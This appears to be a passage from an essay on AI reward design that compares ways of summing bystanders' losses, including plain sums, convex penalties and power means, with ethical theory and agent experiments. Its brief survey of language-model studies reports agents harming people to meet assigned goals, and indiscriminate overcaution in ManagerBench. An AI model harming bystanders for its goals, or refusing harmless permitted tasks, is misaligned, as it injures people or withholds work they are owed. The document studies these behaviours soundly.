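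Another way of aggregating across people, averaging their preferences, is less favourable to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues for self-driving cars. It used answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a car should hit in an unavoidable accident. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed describing each person's answers by a preference vector, a list of weights on features of the outcome such as the age of the victims, and then averaging the vectors. The car would score both outcomes with the average weights and choose the higher-scoring one.

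Feffer and colleagues simplify the population to two groups whose members all agree with one another. Every vector has length 1, so only its direction matters. If the angle between the two groups' vectors is φ, the groups disagree on a share φ/180° of all pairs of outcomes. The average vector lies between them, at an angle ψ from the majority's vector. For a minority that makes up a share m of the population,

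tan ψ = m · sin φ / (1 − m + m · cos φ)

and the minority prevails in a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases. In a short summary under the same title, Feffer (2023) takes a minority of 30% as the example. The formula gives the following figures for it.

| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 4.3% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When the groups want nearly opposite things, their vectors almost cancel and the sum points in the majority's direction, and when the vectors are 180° apart, the minority never wins.

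These figures assume that people report their preferences truthfully. If they exaggerate, the majority can always choose a report that moves the average exactly onto its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could do better by changing its report. For a minority of 30%, a stable outcome exists only if the angle is below about 155°. Above that, the groups keep having reasons to change their reports.

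Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean is worse for the minority, which then loses every dispute even when everyone is truthful. Following one person chosen at random lets the minority win disputes in proportion to its size, but leaves each decision to chance.

Real answers show a similar pattern. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared several rules on the Moral Machine data. A single model trained on everyone's combined answers made the same choice as approval voting, which picks the option with the most support, in 84% of rounds. Five rules designed to give groups proportional influence spread satisfaction much more evenly and left people near the bottom, at the 25th percentile, more satisfied.

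These results are not evidence about the summed penalty, because a preference vector describes what someone thinks should happen, usually to other people, whereas L_i measures what happens to resident i. Every vector also has length 1, so the average doesn't reflect how strongly each person is concerned. A resident who would lose 10 has the same influence on the average as one who would lose 0.1, while in the summed penalty the first counts a hundred times as much. The averaging rule can therefore override a minority with a lot at stake in cases where the sum would protect it.

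Averaging preferences lets a minority win some disputes when the disputes vary, even if it wins fewer than its share. But when the walls and residents stay the same, a robot that minimizes a summed penalty sends the noise to resident 1 every night.

### Language-model agents

The closest tests of language models from 2025 and 2026 do not measure whether models concentrate harm on a few people. Such a test would hold the total harm constant and vary how many people share it, for example by offering a choice between ten people losing 1 each and one person losing 10.

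Several studies examine whether an agent will harm bystanders to meet its own goal. In *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), models made management decisions in which the option that met a target also harmed people. Models chose the harmless option at rates ranging from 7% for Qwen-3-8B to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the caution was indiscriminate. When meeting the target damaged only cheap, replaceable objects, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to do so in just 13% of cases.

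The scenarios also varied the harm percentage between 5% and 15%, and every model avoided harm more often at 15%. A summed penalty would produce this pattern, but so would many rules that take the distribution of harm into account, because the total harm rose along with the number of people affected.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) looked more closely at how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, makes this trade. They asked it to compare goals by importance and harms by severity, then to choose between committing a given harm and losing a given goal. Adding a score for the goal and a score for the harm explained over half of the variation in choices held back for testing. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was. This resembles a task reward minus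 a weighted penalty. But each harm has a single severity score, so the result doesn't show how the model would combine losses to different people.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared single models with groups of models on moral dilemmas such as killing one person to save many, and the groups leaned further towards the sacrifice. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models do not simply count victims. Their answers differed between diverting a runaway trolley with a lever and pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it, although both kill one person to save several. In all these cases the sacrifice also lowers the total harm, so a preference for a smaller total and a tolerance for concentrated harm lead to the same answer.

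Other studies estimate how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. These exchange rates work like unequal caring coefficients because they depend on who the victim is. They may not be stable, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which it is deployed.

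Researchers have measured the concentration of benefits, but not of harms. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. Each task counted as a benefit to the model that received it. Giving most tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the computing used, but was less fair than spreading them out.

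The study measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one recipient gets everything. Assigning tasks at random gave a coefficient of 0.18, while the 20 models ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, so all of them concentrated tasks more than chance would. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest so far scored higher than all 20 models on the study's combined measure of fairness and efficiency.

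It is uncertain whether models would treat harms the same way. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own share of a treasure. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did, but they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else and left them worse off.

Asking a model about its principles may not show whether it would concentrate harm on a few people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used standard questionnaires and choice tasks to estimate models' aversion to inequality, among other things. These estimates did not consistently predict what the models did in games about shared resources, but estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in another. A test of concentrated harm would therefore have to observe an agent's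 choices as it works, with real differences in convenience between spreading a loss and imposing it on one person.

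## Is it wrong to ignore who bears the loss?

The robot directs all the noise at resident 1 to reduce the total by 1%. The plain sum has a serious defence, even though this result looks like a decisive objection to it. The defence starts from assumptions that don't involve sums or noise.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The defence comes from the economist John Harsanyi and uses gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A person maximises expected utility if we can give every outcome a number, the person's utility, so that the person always ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, restates as claims about what is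 better:

1. The overall ranking of gambles, from society's point of view, follows expected utility.
2. The ranking of gambles for each individual follows expected utility.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Under these premises, the overall value of a gamble is a weighted sum of individual utilities, a_1·u_1 + … + a_n·u_n.

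A draw among the ten residents shows how the premises lead to this conclusion. Suppose the robot picks one resident by lot and makes all the noise at that door, so that the resident loses 10. Each resident then has a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 1, so the draw is as good for each of them as the certain loss of 1 in option A. By the third premise, the draw and option A are therefore equally good overall. By the first premise, the draw is worth the average of its ten possible results. Each result is a case of option B, and if the residents count equally, all ten are equally good. Option B is therefore as good as the draw, and so as good as option A. If the resident picked lost only 9.9, the draw would be better than option A for all ten, and by the same steps option C would be better than option A.

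*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem allows some people to count for more than others, so the condition that residents count equally has to be added. The weights also depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, cite an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which halving one person's utility numbers means doubling that person's weight. The theorem thus supports adding utilities, but it doesn't determine which caring coefficients a designer should use.

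### The premise about unanimity

A designer who prefers option A to option C has to reject at least one premise. The second premise holds by construction in the simulated kitchen, because a value function there is an expected total of rewards. The first premise holds for the robot, since a reinforcement learner maximises expected reward whatever the designer subtracts from it. Whether the first premise should hold for society is more controversial, partly because it rules out valuing a random draw for its fairness. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, replied that the rules of expected utility are inescapable in serious policy decisions.

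A penalty that grows faster than the loss conflicts with the third premise. Suppose the robot squares each loss before adding. Option A then has a penalty of 10, and the draw with a loss of 9.9 has a penalty of about 98. The robot chooses option A, even though every resident has a lower expected loss under the draw.

Greaves collects several reasons for doubting this premise. Anyone who values equality in itself can reject it, because the draw is sure to produce an unequal outcome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that we should decide as we would with full information. The designer already knows that one resident will lose 9.9 and nine will lose nothing, but not which resident will lose. With full information, that resident would prefer option A, so the residents would no longer be unanimous. Mongin and d'Aspremont object that people's agreement may rest on false beliefs, which deserve less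 deference than their tastes, but this objection doesn't apply here because all ten residents know the odds.

The objection from full information seems to me the most damaging of these for the noise case. If we accept it, though, the robot will sometimes refuse an option that everybody affected would have chosen.

### Taking turns

In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society. The observer expects to lose 0.99 from the draw and 1 from option A, and so prefers the lower total. Resident 1 can answer that the chance is imaginary. A more practical argument replaces this imagined chance with real turns. Over many decisions, the burden falls on different people, and each of them gains more from the lower totals than they lose when their turn comes.

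If a different flat has the best wall each night, every resident has lost 9.9 once after ten nights. Under option A every resident would have lost 1 ten times, so concentrating the loss leaves everyone 0.1 better off. This result depends entirely on how often each resident bears the loss, as the figures for 100 nights show.

| Who gets the noise | Loss per resident with concentration | Loss per resident with option A |
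|---|---|---|
| each resident in strict rotation | 99 | 100 |
| one resident drawn at random each night | 99 on average, but about 42% of residents lose more than 100 | 100 |
| resident 1 every night | 990 for resident 1, 0 for the others | 100 |

Random turns even out eventually, but slowly when concentration saves only 1%. It would take about 350,000 nights, or more than 950 years, for a resident's expected gain to reach twice the standard deviation of their total loss. If concentration halved the total, so that one resident lost 5 instead of ten losing 1 each, it would take 36 nights, after which only about 2% of residents would be worse off. The argument from turns therefore works well when concentration saves a lot, but poorly when it saves 1%.

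The argument fails altogether in the last row of the table, where the walls stay the same, because the summed penalty gives the robot no reason to rotate. It also assumes that people stay in the building long enough to collect their gains, and that no single turn does harm that later savings can't make up for, such as killing someone.

### Nine quiet evenings that belong to other people

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) thought that the sum appeals to people because they compare a society to a single person. A person may reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later. Classical utilitarians extend this reasoning to society by imagining a sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and then looks for the greatest total. Rawls objects that this treats many people as one: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction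 between persons."

Suppose one person has to put up with 10 units of noise, either spread over ten evenings or all on one, and having it all on one evening reduces the loss from 10 to 9.9. Choosing the single evening makes sense because the person who suffers also gets the nine quiet evenings, whereas in option C nine other people get the quiet.

Rawls adds that the classical view does use equality to break ties, a rule he finds in the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. A robot with this rule would choose option A over option B, but the rule makes no difference to option C, which wins outright.

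Rawls also gives the utilitarian's reply that ordinary rules of justice, including those against sacrificing a few people for the many, are good because following them nearly always produces the greatest total. This reply has some force for a whole society, where people would live in fear of being sacrificed next if these rules were broken. It is weaker for the robot, whose reward doesn't include that fear unless someone has put it into the value functions.

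Another reply is that the robot has to weigh losses to different people somehow, because every available option harms someone. Squaring the losses still involves such weighing, and a loss of 9.9 to resident 1 still counts for less than a loss of 1 to each of 99 other people. Taken strictly, Rawls's complaint therefore also applies to the repairs. His own alternative favours the worst-off group, but he proposed it for a society's basic institutions, and it doesn't automatically apply to one night's noise. Fleurbaey and colleagues report Harsanyi's objection that giving the worst-off this priority is too absolute, since people who choose together do accept finite trade-offs.

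### Worse off, or losing more?

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit describes the priority view, which still adds up benefits across people but weights them differently: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He uses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who can move to the city, where their disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where their healthy child would flourish.

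| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The suburb has the higher total wellbeing. On the priority view the city may be better, but only if the priority is strong enough for one unit for the disabled child to outweigh five for the healthy one. If we add the square roots of the children's wellbeing, the suburb still wins, by 8.00 to 7.63. If we add the reciprocals instead and count the lower total as better, the city wins very narrowly, with 1/20 + 1/10 against 1/25 + 1/9 for the suburb. Parfit gives no formula for how strong the priority should be and leaves it to judgement.

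The priority view differs from a preference for equality. A robot penalized only for inequality could improve its score by making the other nine residents as badly off as resident 1. Parfit calls this problem the levelling down objection. The priority view avoids it because, on that view, a further loss always makes things worse, whoever bears it. Parfit compares being badly off to being at a high altitude, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down.

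The comparison also doesn't quite match the robot's penalty, because altitude is a level and L_i is a drop. Suppose the robot must lower either one resident from 100 to 90 or another from 20 to 15. Squaring the losses gives 100 for the first and 25 for the second, so the robot harms the resident who is already badly off. Adding the square roots of wellbeing favours harming the better-off resident instead, because the first drop reduces the total by about 0.51 and the second by about 0.60. A penalty that is convex in loss follows the priority view only if everyone starts at roughly the same level, as we can assume for the ten residents. Otherwise the designer also needs to know each person's level of wellbeing. A value function for making supper doesn't include that, since a student with a value of −8 tonight may have a good life overall or a bad one.

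Utilitarians can answer that the priority view counts the same thing twice, since a plain sum already favours the poor whenever money does more for them. Parfit holds that, in addition to resources having diminishing utility, utility has diminishing moral importance. He separates the two ideas by stipulating that each unit on his scale is an equal benefit however well off the recipient is. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends the principle that benefits to the worse off matter more, but argues that the priority view itself fails.

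### Minus one per step

A similar utilitarian answer applies to the robot. If V_i fully measured resident i's wellbeing, it would already include the extra pain of a heavy loss, so we could add up the losses without correction. On this account, option C looks monstrous because we picture a ruined night, when a loss of 9.9 is actually slightly less bad than ten minor nuisances combined.

That warning about thought experiments is fair, but it depends on value functions that designers seldom have. Alamdari and colleagues describe theirs as a proxy for the welfare of others, and their rewards are simple numbers chosen for small grid worlds. In the garden experiment, the owner loses 20 when somebody walks through the garden, so a trampled garden counts as much as one extra step for each of twenty people.

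The loss from being unable to do one's task varies even more. It is unlimited in the kitchen but only 1 in the mail room, before being multiplied by the coefficient. In the version of the box-building experiment where both agents act at once, the loss is 100, so the second agent scores −123 if the first keeps the key and −33 if the first returns it. If the loss were 10, the second agent would score −33 either way, and the first would have no reason to return the key.

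This means that the utilitarian can't defend a sum of such numbers by saying that they already include wellbeing, though it isn't a fault in an experiment about how coefficients change behaviour. The authors warn that an agent with inaccurate value functions may do harm.

A better source of numbers would be people's own choices between gambles, which Harsanyi's theorem already uses. Suppose the robot offers a resident a choice between a guaranteed amount of noise and a coin toss that gives either no noise or 10 units. A resident for whom every unit is equally bad will accept up to 5 guaranteed units, and one for whom 10 units is more than twice as bad as 5 will accept more. If the harm grows as a power p of the noise, the largest guaranteed amount the resident will accept, k, determines p, because k^p = 10^p / 2.

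| Most noise the resident accepts for certain | Exponent p |
|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 |
| 6 units | 1.36 |
| 7 units | 1.94 |
| 8 units | 3.11 |

Sen and the economist John Weymark doubt that such numbers measure wellbeing, since a cautious person may accept 7 units only because they dislike risk. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the problem by supposing that a resident's wellbeing is the cube of their utility from gambles. Adding up utilities then gives the same overall ranking as adding up the cube roots of wellbeing. Greaves replies that the dispute is largely about words, because "wellbeing" did not refer to one exact scale before decision theory. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, favours a different unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If two methods gave different exponents for the same resident, a designer would have to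 choose one and disclose that choice.

### Two reasons to transform a loss

A designer who raises losses to a power may therefore be doing either of two things, and the formula can be the same for both. The designer may be correcting a poor measure of harm, since 10 units of noise do more than ten times the harm of one and the measure misses this. Or the designer may accept the measure as accurate but give a unit of harm more weight when it falls on someone who is losing a lot.

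A case with only one affected resident separates the two reasons for squaring losses. Suppose the robot must choose between a certain loss of 5 for resident 1 and an even chance of a loss of 9.8 or nothing. The expected losses are 5 and 4.9. Squaring the losses gives expected penalties of 25 and about 48, so the robot takes the certain loss. If the exponent corrects the measure accurately, resident 1 agrees, because 9.8 units of noise are nearly four times as bad as 5. If the losses were already accurate, resident 1 would rather take the chance, and the robot has overruled the only person affected. Priority among people is an odd reason to overrule resident 1, because the choice affects no one else.

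The right strength for a correction is a question of fact. Residents' choices or sleep records can show that an exponent is wrong, and the right exponent will differ between kinds of harm. It should be above 1 for noise that ruins a night gradually, but below 1 for noise that does most of its harm by waking a resident. In the second case, a designer who aims only for accuracy has to accept that the robot should keep to one door.

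The strength of a priority has no such test. Parfit notes that diminishing utility has exceptions, whereas diminishing moral importance always holds because it is a moral claim. Once the harms are in a common unit, a priority exponent should therefore be above 1 for all of them, including noise and delay. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, place finite priority of this kind between the plain sum and a rule that always favours the worst-off person, which leaves a very wide range. Within that range, the designer has to decide how much extra total loss to accept to spare one person a heavy loss, and should expect the residents to disagree.

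Both reasons can apply at once, in which case the exponents multiply. If the harm of noise grows with exponent 1.36 and the designer gives priority with exponent 1.47, the penalty raises the units of noise to a power of about 2. A designer who records only the 2 won't know how to adjust it when a better value function already includes the lost sleep. The exponent should then fall to 1.47. A designer who doesn't believe in priority should have used 1.36 from the start, and should return to the plain sum once the better value function is in use.

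## Penalties that grow faster than the loss

A designer who wants the robot to avoid heavy losses to one person can apply a function f to each bystander's loss before adding. The robot's reward is then

r − β · (f(L_1) + f(L_2) + … + f(L_n))

With f(L) = L, this is the plain sum. To protect resident 1, f must get steeper as L grows, so that the tenth unit of loss adds more to the penalty than the first. A function with this shape is convex, yet people often call the proposal a "concave transform". Both names are correct, but they refer to different quantities, and a designer who mistakenly applies a concave function to the loss makes the problem worse.

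### Concave in welfare, convex in loss

Economists usually transform welfare, where a higher number is better. If the transform g is concave, each further unit of loss lowers its value by more than the one before. If we write a loss of L as a welfare of −L, the penalty is f(L) = −g(−L), which is convex whenever g is concave. In the 2023 paper, Cousins uses both names: "concave utility transforms (convex disutility transforms)".

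The mistake is to apply one of economists' concave welfare functions to losses. One example is the square root (the p = ½ rule), which makes the robot prefer to harm one resident severely.

| Function of each loss | Option A: ten lose 1 | Option B: one loses 10 | Option C: one loses 9.9 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square root | 10 | 3.16 | 3.15 | C |
| the loss itself | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | C |
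| square | 10 | 100 | 98.0 | A |

The logarithm fails in the same way, since summing ln(1 + L) gives 6.9 for A and 2.4 for B. A designer can compute both penalties before training and check that A's is lower.

Another approach is to subtract each loss from a starting welfare level W and add up the square roots of the results. W must be at least as large as the largest possible loss, so that no square root is taken of a negative number. Cousins points out that the choice of W is otherwise arbitrary. As W grows, the rule approaches the plain sum. In the building, W = 10 gives a total of 30.0 for A and 28.8 for C, so the robot spreads the noise. It still does so at W = 225 but switches to C at W = 226, because the square root is almost a straight line that far from zero. The designer may accept this if W measures how well off the residents are, but if W is only there to keep the numbers from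 being negative, whether the rule protects resident 1 depends on an arbitrary setting.

### The exchange rate between two people

To see how strongly a function f protects people, suppose the robot can reduce resident a's loss by a small amount δ if it increases resident b's loss by ε. The penalty falls by f′(L_a) · δ and rises by f′(L_b) · ε, where f′ is the slope of f. The robot is indifferent when the two are equal, which means

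ε / δ = f′(L_a) / f′(L_b)

The exchange rate is how much extra loss to resident b the robot accepts to spare resident a one unit of loss. Under the plain sum, the rate is always 1. If f raises each loss to a power p, the rate is (L_a / L_b)^(p − 1). When a has lost 10 and b has lost 1, the rate is 3.2 for p = 1.5, 10 for p = 2 and 100 for p = 3.

These slopes work like caring coefficients, except that they depend on how much a person has lost rather than on who they are. The same weights appear in a game that Cousins uses to study fairness. One player designs a society, and another decides how much each inhabitant counts. The second player can steer a self-interested designer towards a fairer society by weighting each inhabitant's loss in proportion to L^(p − 1).

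Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, describes the same choice in terms of goods. A plain sum is adequate only for perfect substitutes, where more of one good fully makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes are the opposite case, because extra right shoes are nearly worthless without left ones. A robot that uses a plain sum treats one resident's quiet night as a perfect substitute for another's. With a convex penalty, it still trades one for the other, but as their losses become more unequal, the resident who has lost less must gain more to offset each further loss to the other.

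### The noise under squared losses

In the version where the robot can divide the noise freely, resident 1 loses 0.99 per unit and everyone else loses 1.00. With squared losses, the robot minimises

(0.99 · x_1)² + x_2² + … + x_10²

At the minimum, a little more noise must add the same amount to the penalty at every door, or the robot could lower the penalty by moving some noise from one door to another. The penalty's slope is 2 · 0.9801 · x_1 at resident 1's door and 2 · x_i at a neighbour's, and setting these equal gives x_i = 0.9801 · x_1. The amounts add up to 10, so resident 1 gets about 1.02 units and each neighbour gets just under 1. The largest loss falls from 9.9 in option C to about 1.01, while the total loss rises from 9.9 to about 9.99.

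The result is also less sensitive to small errors. If resident 1 lost 1.01 per unit instead of 0.99, the noise at that door would fall from 1.02 units to 0.98, whereas under the plain sum it would fall from 10 to 0.

Concentration saves so little here that an exponent only slightly above 1 would prevent it. The choice of exponent matters more when concentration saves a lot. The table compares the original wall with a much thicker one, behind which resident 1 loses only 0.5 per unit.

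| Exponent p | Resident 1's loss at 0.99 per unit | Total loss | Resident 1's loss at 0.5 per unit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | 9.90 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.09 | 9.99 | 4.98 | 5.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 9.99 | 2.35 | 7.65 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 9.99 | 1.54 | 8.46 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 9.99 | 1.20 | 8.80 |
| minimise the largest loss | 1.00 | 9.99 | 0.91 | 9.09 |

With the thick wall and p = 2, the neighbours together lose 6.92 so that resident 1 loses 3.46 less. That is a large loss for that benefit, and a designer who thinks it too large should choose a smaller exponent. In the original example, convex penalties seem to add almost nothing to the total loss because the walls are almost identical.

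The function has to act on each resident's total loss. If the robot harms resident 1 by one unit on each of ten steps and the designer squares each step's loss, the penalty is 10 instead of 100, and the protection against concentrated harm is lost. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal* (2024) proves that the standard exponential, power and quadratic functions of a total cannot in general be rewritten as ordinary rewards for single steps. The considerate agent of Alamdari and colleagues avoids this problem because it receives its penalty once, for the final state, when each L_i is complete.

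### Which functions the axioms allow

Many functions are convex, so a designer needs some way to choose. Cousins starts from five conditions on a measure of total harm:

- If someone loses more and nobody loses less, the measure rises.
- The measure is anonymous.
- Tiny changes in the losses do not make the ranking jump.
- People who lose the same amount under both options do not affect which option ranks higher.
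- Multiplying everyone's loss by the same number does not change the ranking.

The Debreu–Gorman theorem implies that any such measure must rank outcomes by summing either a power or the logarithm of each loss. If the measure also has to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle for harm, it must sum powers with an exponent p of at least 1.

Two more conditions fix the scale: the measure doubles when every loss doubles, and it equals 1 when everyone loses 1. The only measure left is the power mean, which Cousins uses as the general form of malfare:

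M_p = ((L_1^p + … + L_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Option A has a power mean of 1 for every p. Option B has a power mean of 1 for p = 1, about 3.2 for p = 2, about 5.6 for p = 4 and about 7.9 for p = 10. As p grows, Option B's power mean approaches 10, the largest single loss.

In this limit, the measure counts only the largest individual loss. If resident 1 is going to lose 9.9 whatever the robot does, the robot has no reason to spare the other nine any loss below 9.9. This breaks the first condition, so the worst-case measure is a limit of the acceptable measures but is not acceptable itself.

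The argument relies heavily on the fifth condition, which a designer can reasonably reject. It requires that if ten losses of 0.01 are better than one loss of 0.03, then ten losses of 100 are better than one of 300. Someone might think that distribution is unimportant among trivial losses but very important among severe ones, and exponential functions allow for that view.

### Powers, exponentials and the unit of loss

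An exponential penalty for a loss of L is e^(kL) − 1, where k sets how quickly the penalty grows. Its exchange rate is e^(k(L_a − L_b)), which depends on the difference between the two losses, while the rate for a power penalty depends on their ratio. With k = 1, if one person has lost 1 unit more than another, the robot accepts about 2.7 units of loss to the person who has lost less to spare the other person one unit. The rate is the same for losses of 0 and 1 as for losses of 9 and 10. For losses of 1 and 10, it is about 8,100.

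The ranking can therefore change when the designer changes the unit. Suppose the robot can either make one resident lose 3 or make all ten lose 1 each. The second pair of columns shows the same losses in a unit ten times as large.

| Penalty | One resident loses 3 | Ten lose 1 | One resident loses 0.3 | Ten lose 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squares | 9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| exponential, k = 1 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

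The robot with squared losses chooses the single victim in both units. The robot with the exponential penalty spreads the loss in the first unit and concentrates it in the second, although nothing in the building has changed. To keep its behaviour the same, the designer would have to raise k from 1 to 10 when changing the unit. A designer who publishes an exponential penalty must therefore also state the unit. If the penalty is a power of the loss, changing the unit requires only a new penalty weight.

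The exponential handles very small losses better than a power above 1. Even the first bit of loss to an unharmed person adds to the exponential penalty at rate k, whereas a power above 1 has a slope of zero at that point, which is its main weakness.

### Why taking the root can harm more people

The power mean takes a p-th root at the end, while the robot's penalty in the noise example just adds squares. Cousins notes that the two forms rank lists of losses identically. But in a robot's reward, the penalty is traded off against the task, so the root makes a large difference. The table leaves out the division by n, which does not affect the argument.

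| Losses | Sum of squares | Square root of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| one resident loses 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one resident loses 10 | 100 | 10 |
| two residents lose 10 each | 200 | 14.1 |
| ten residents lose 10 each | 1,000 | 31.6 |

With the sum of squares, every resident who loses 10 adds 100 to the penalty. With the square root of that sum, the first adds 10, the second adds 4.1 and the tenth adds only 1.6. Suppose the robot earns 5 units of task reward for each flat where it works, and each resident there loses 10. At β = 1, a robot that uses the root would not work in just one flat, because the reward would be 5 and the penalty 10. But working in all ten flats brings a reward of 50 and a penalty of 31.6, so it disturbs all ten residents. A robot that uses the sum of squares, or even the plain sum, disturbs none of them.

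The root keeps the penalty in the same unit as the losses. Without it, doubling every loss quadruples a squared penalty, and with β = 1 the robot gives up as much as 100 units of task reward to prevent one loss of 10. A convex penalty can match the plain sum at one size of loss but not at all sizes. If the designer lowers β to 0.1, the penalty for a loss of 10 is 10 again, but the penalty for a loss of 1 is only 0.1.

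The root also makes the measure easier to estimate. If every estimated loss is within 0.5 of the true one, the power mean is within 0.5 of its true value for any p of at least 1. By Cousins's formula, with ten residents and losses between 0 and 10, about 1,200 independent observations per resident are enough to estimate the power mean to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. Without the root, an error of 0.5 in a single loss of 10 changes its square by about 10. So the power mean is a good way to report harm, but a robot that trades harm against its task should be penalized by the sum without the root.

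### Tests of convex penalties

The most direct test of such functions in reinforcement learning comes from Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. Their main proposal, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms the value x of each of an agent's objectives before adding:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

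The logarithm makes further gains count for less, and the exponential makes further losses count for more. For a loss of L, x is −L and the penalty is e^L − 1, which is the exponential penalty with k = 1. A penalty that ignores gains would use only the exponential half of the function.

They trained agents in four grid worlds, each with one reward for the task and another for safety. In two of them, the agent carries bottles to a destination and may drop some on the way. Dropped bottles break in one version, but the agent can pick them up again in the other. In the third, Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer route that keeps the move reversible. In the fourth, the agent can take a shortcut through doors, which it should close behind it.

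A separate score, hidden from the agents, combined task performance with a penalty for lasting damage. The comparison included a plain sum and a threshold rule by Vamplew and colleagues, under which an agent brings safety up to a set level before it pursues the task. The agents learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers then scored them over another 100. The last column shows a variant with the safety reward multiplied by 100.

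| Grid world | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Plain sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.62 |

SFELLA clearly beat the unscaled plain sum in three of the four worlds. The paper's abstract reports that SFELLA matched the threshold rule after learning, but it did not in Sokoban. A score of −4 there fits an agent that pushes the box into the corner, and 40 fits one that takes the careful route. SFELLA's average was 4.36, which is what we would expect if 19 of the 100 trained agents had learned the careful route.

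SFELLA's advantage was faster learning. During training it outscored the threshold rule by 6.54 to 1.81 with breakable bottles, and by smaller margins with doors and unbreakable bottles. But in Sokoban it scored −10.29, against 10.76 for the threshold rule. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas), reported 11.06 for SFELLA in Sokoban at the same settings, so the low Sokoban score seems fragile.

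The last column of the table further weakens the case for a convex function. In every world, a plain sum with a large enough weight on safety matched the best rule or came within 0.1 of it. This makes sense because each world has only one safety objective, so a larger weight can have the same effect as a steeper curve. This doesn't hold with ten residents, because option C still scores best under the plain sum when the weight is raised.

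The researchers also tested a rule called SEBA, which squares the safety loss, and it scored about the same as the unscaled plain sum. They explain that SEBA needs a safety measure that is never above zero, but their environments gave positive rewards for undoing damage. The loss L_i is never below zero, so −L_i meets this requirement. SEBA's poor result is therefore only weak evidence against squaring, though it suggests checking the sign of a safety measure before squaring it.

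A later experiment in the same paper is closer to the noise example. An agent could collect food at one tile and drink at another, with an empty tile in between, and collecting either resource used up the other. With a plain sum, the agent settled on one resource to avoid the losses from crossing, just as a robot stays at one door to avoid the walk. With SFELLA, or with a similar exponential rule by Rolf, the agent went back and forth.

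All of these tests combine an agent's objectives rather than losses to different people. Smith and colleagues suggest that each objective could represent one person's preferences, which would make balancing them a form of fairness, but they did not test that version. The later benchmarks by Pihlakas include objectives with an upper limit, such as having enough food, and treat many safety goals as soft constraints whose weight should grow exponentially with the deviation. An agent also earns a cooperation score each time it lets another agent reach a resource. Such a benchmark can detect a greedy agent, but it cannot show how the agent divides harm among bystanders unless it measures each bystander's loss separately.

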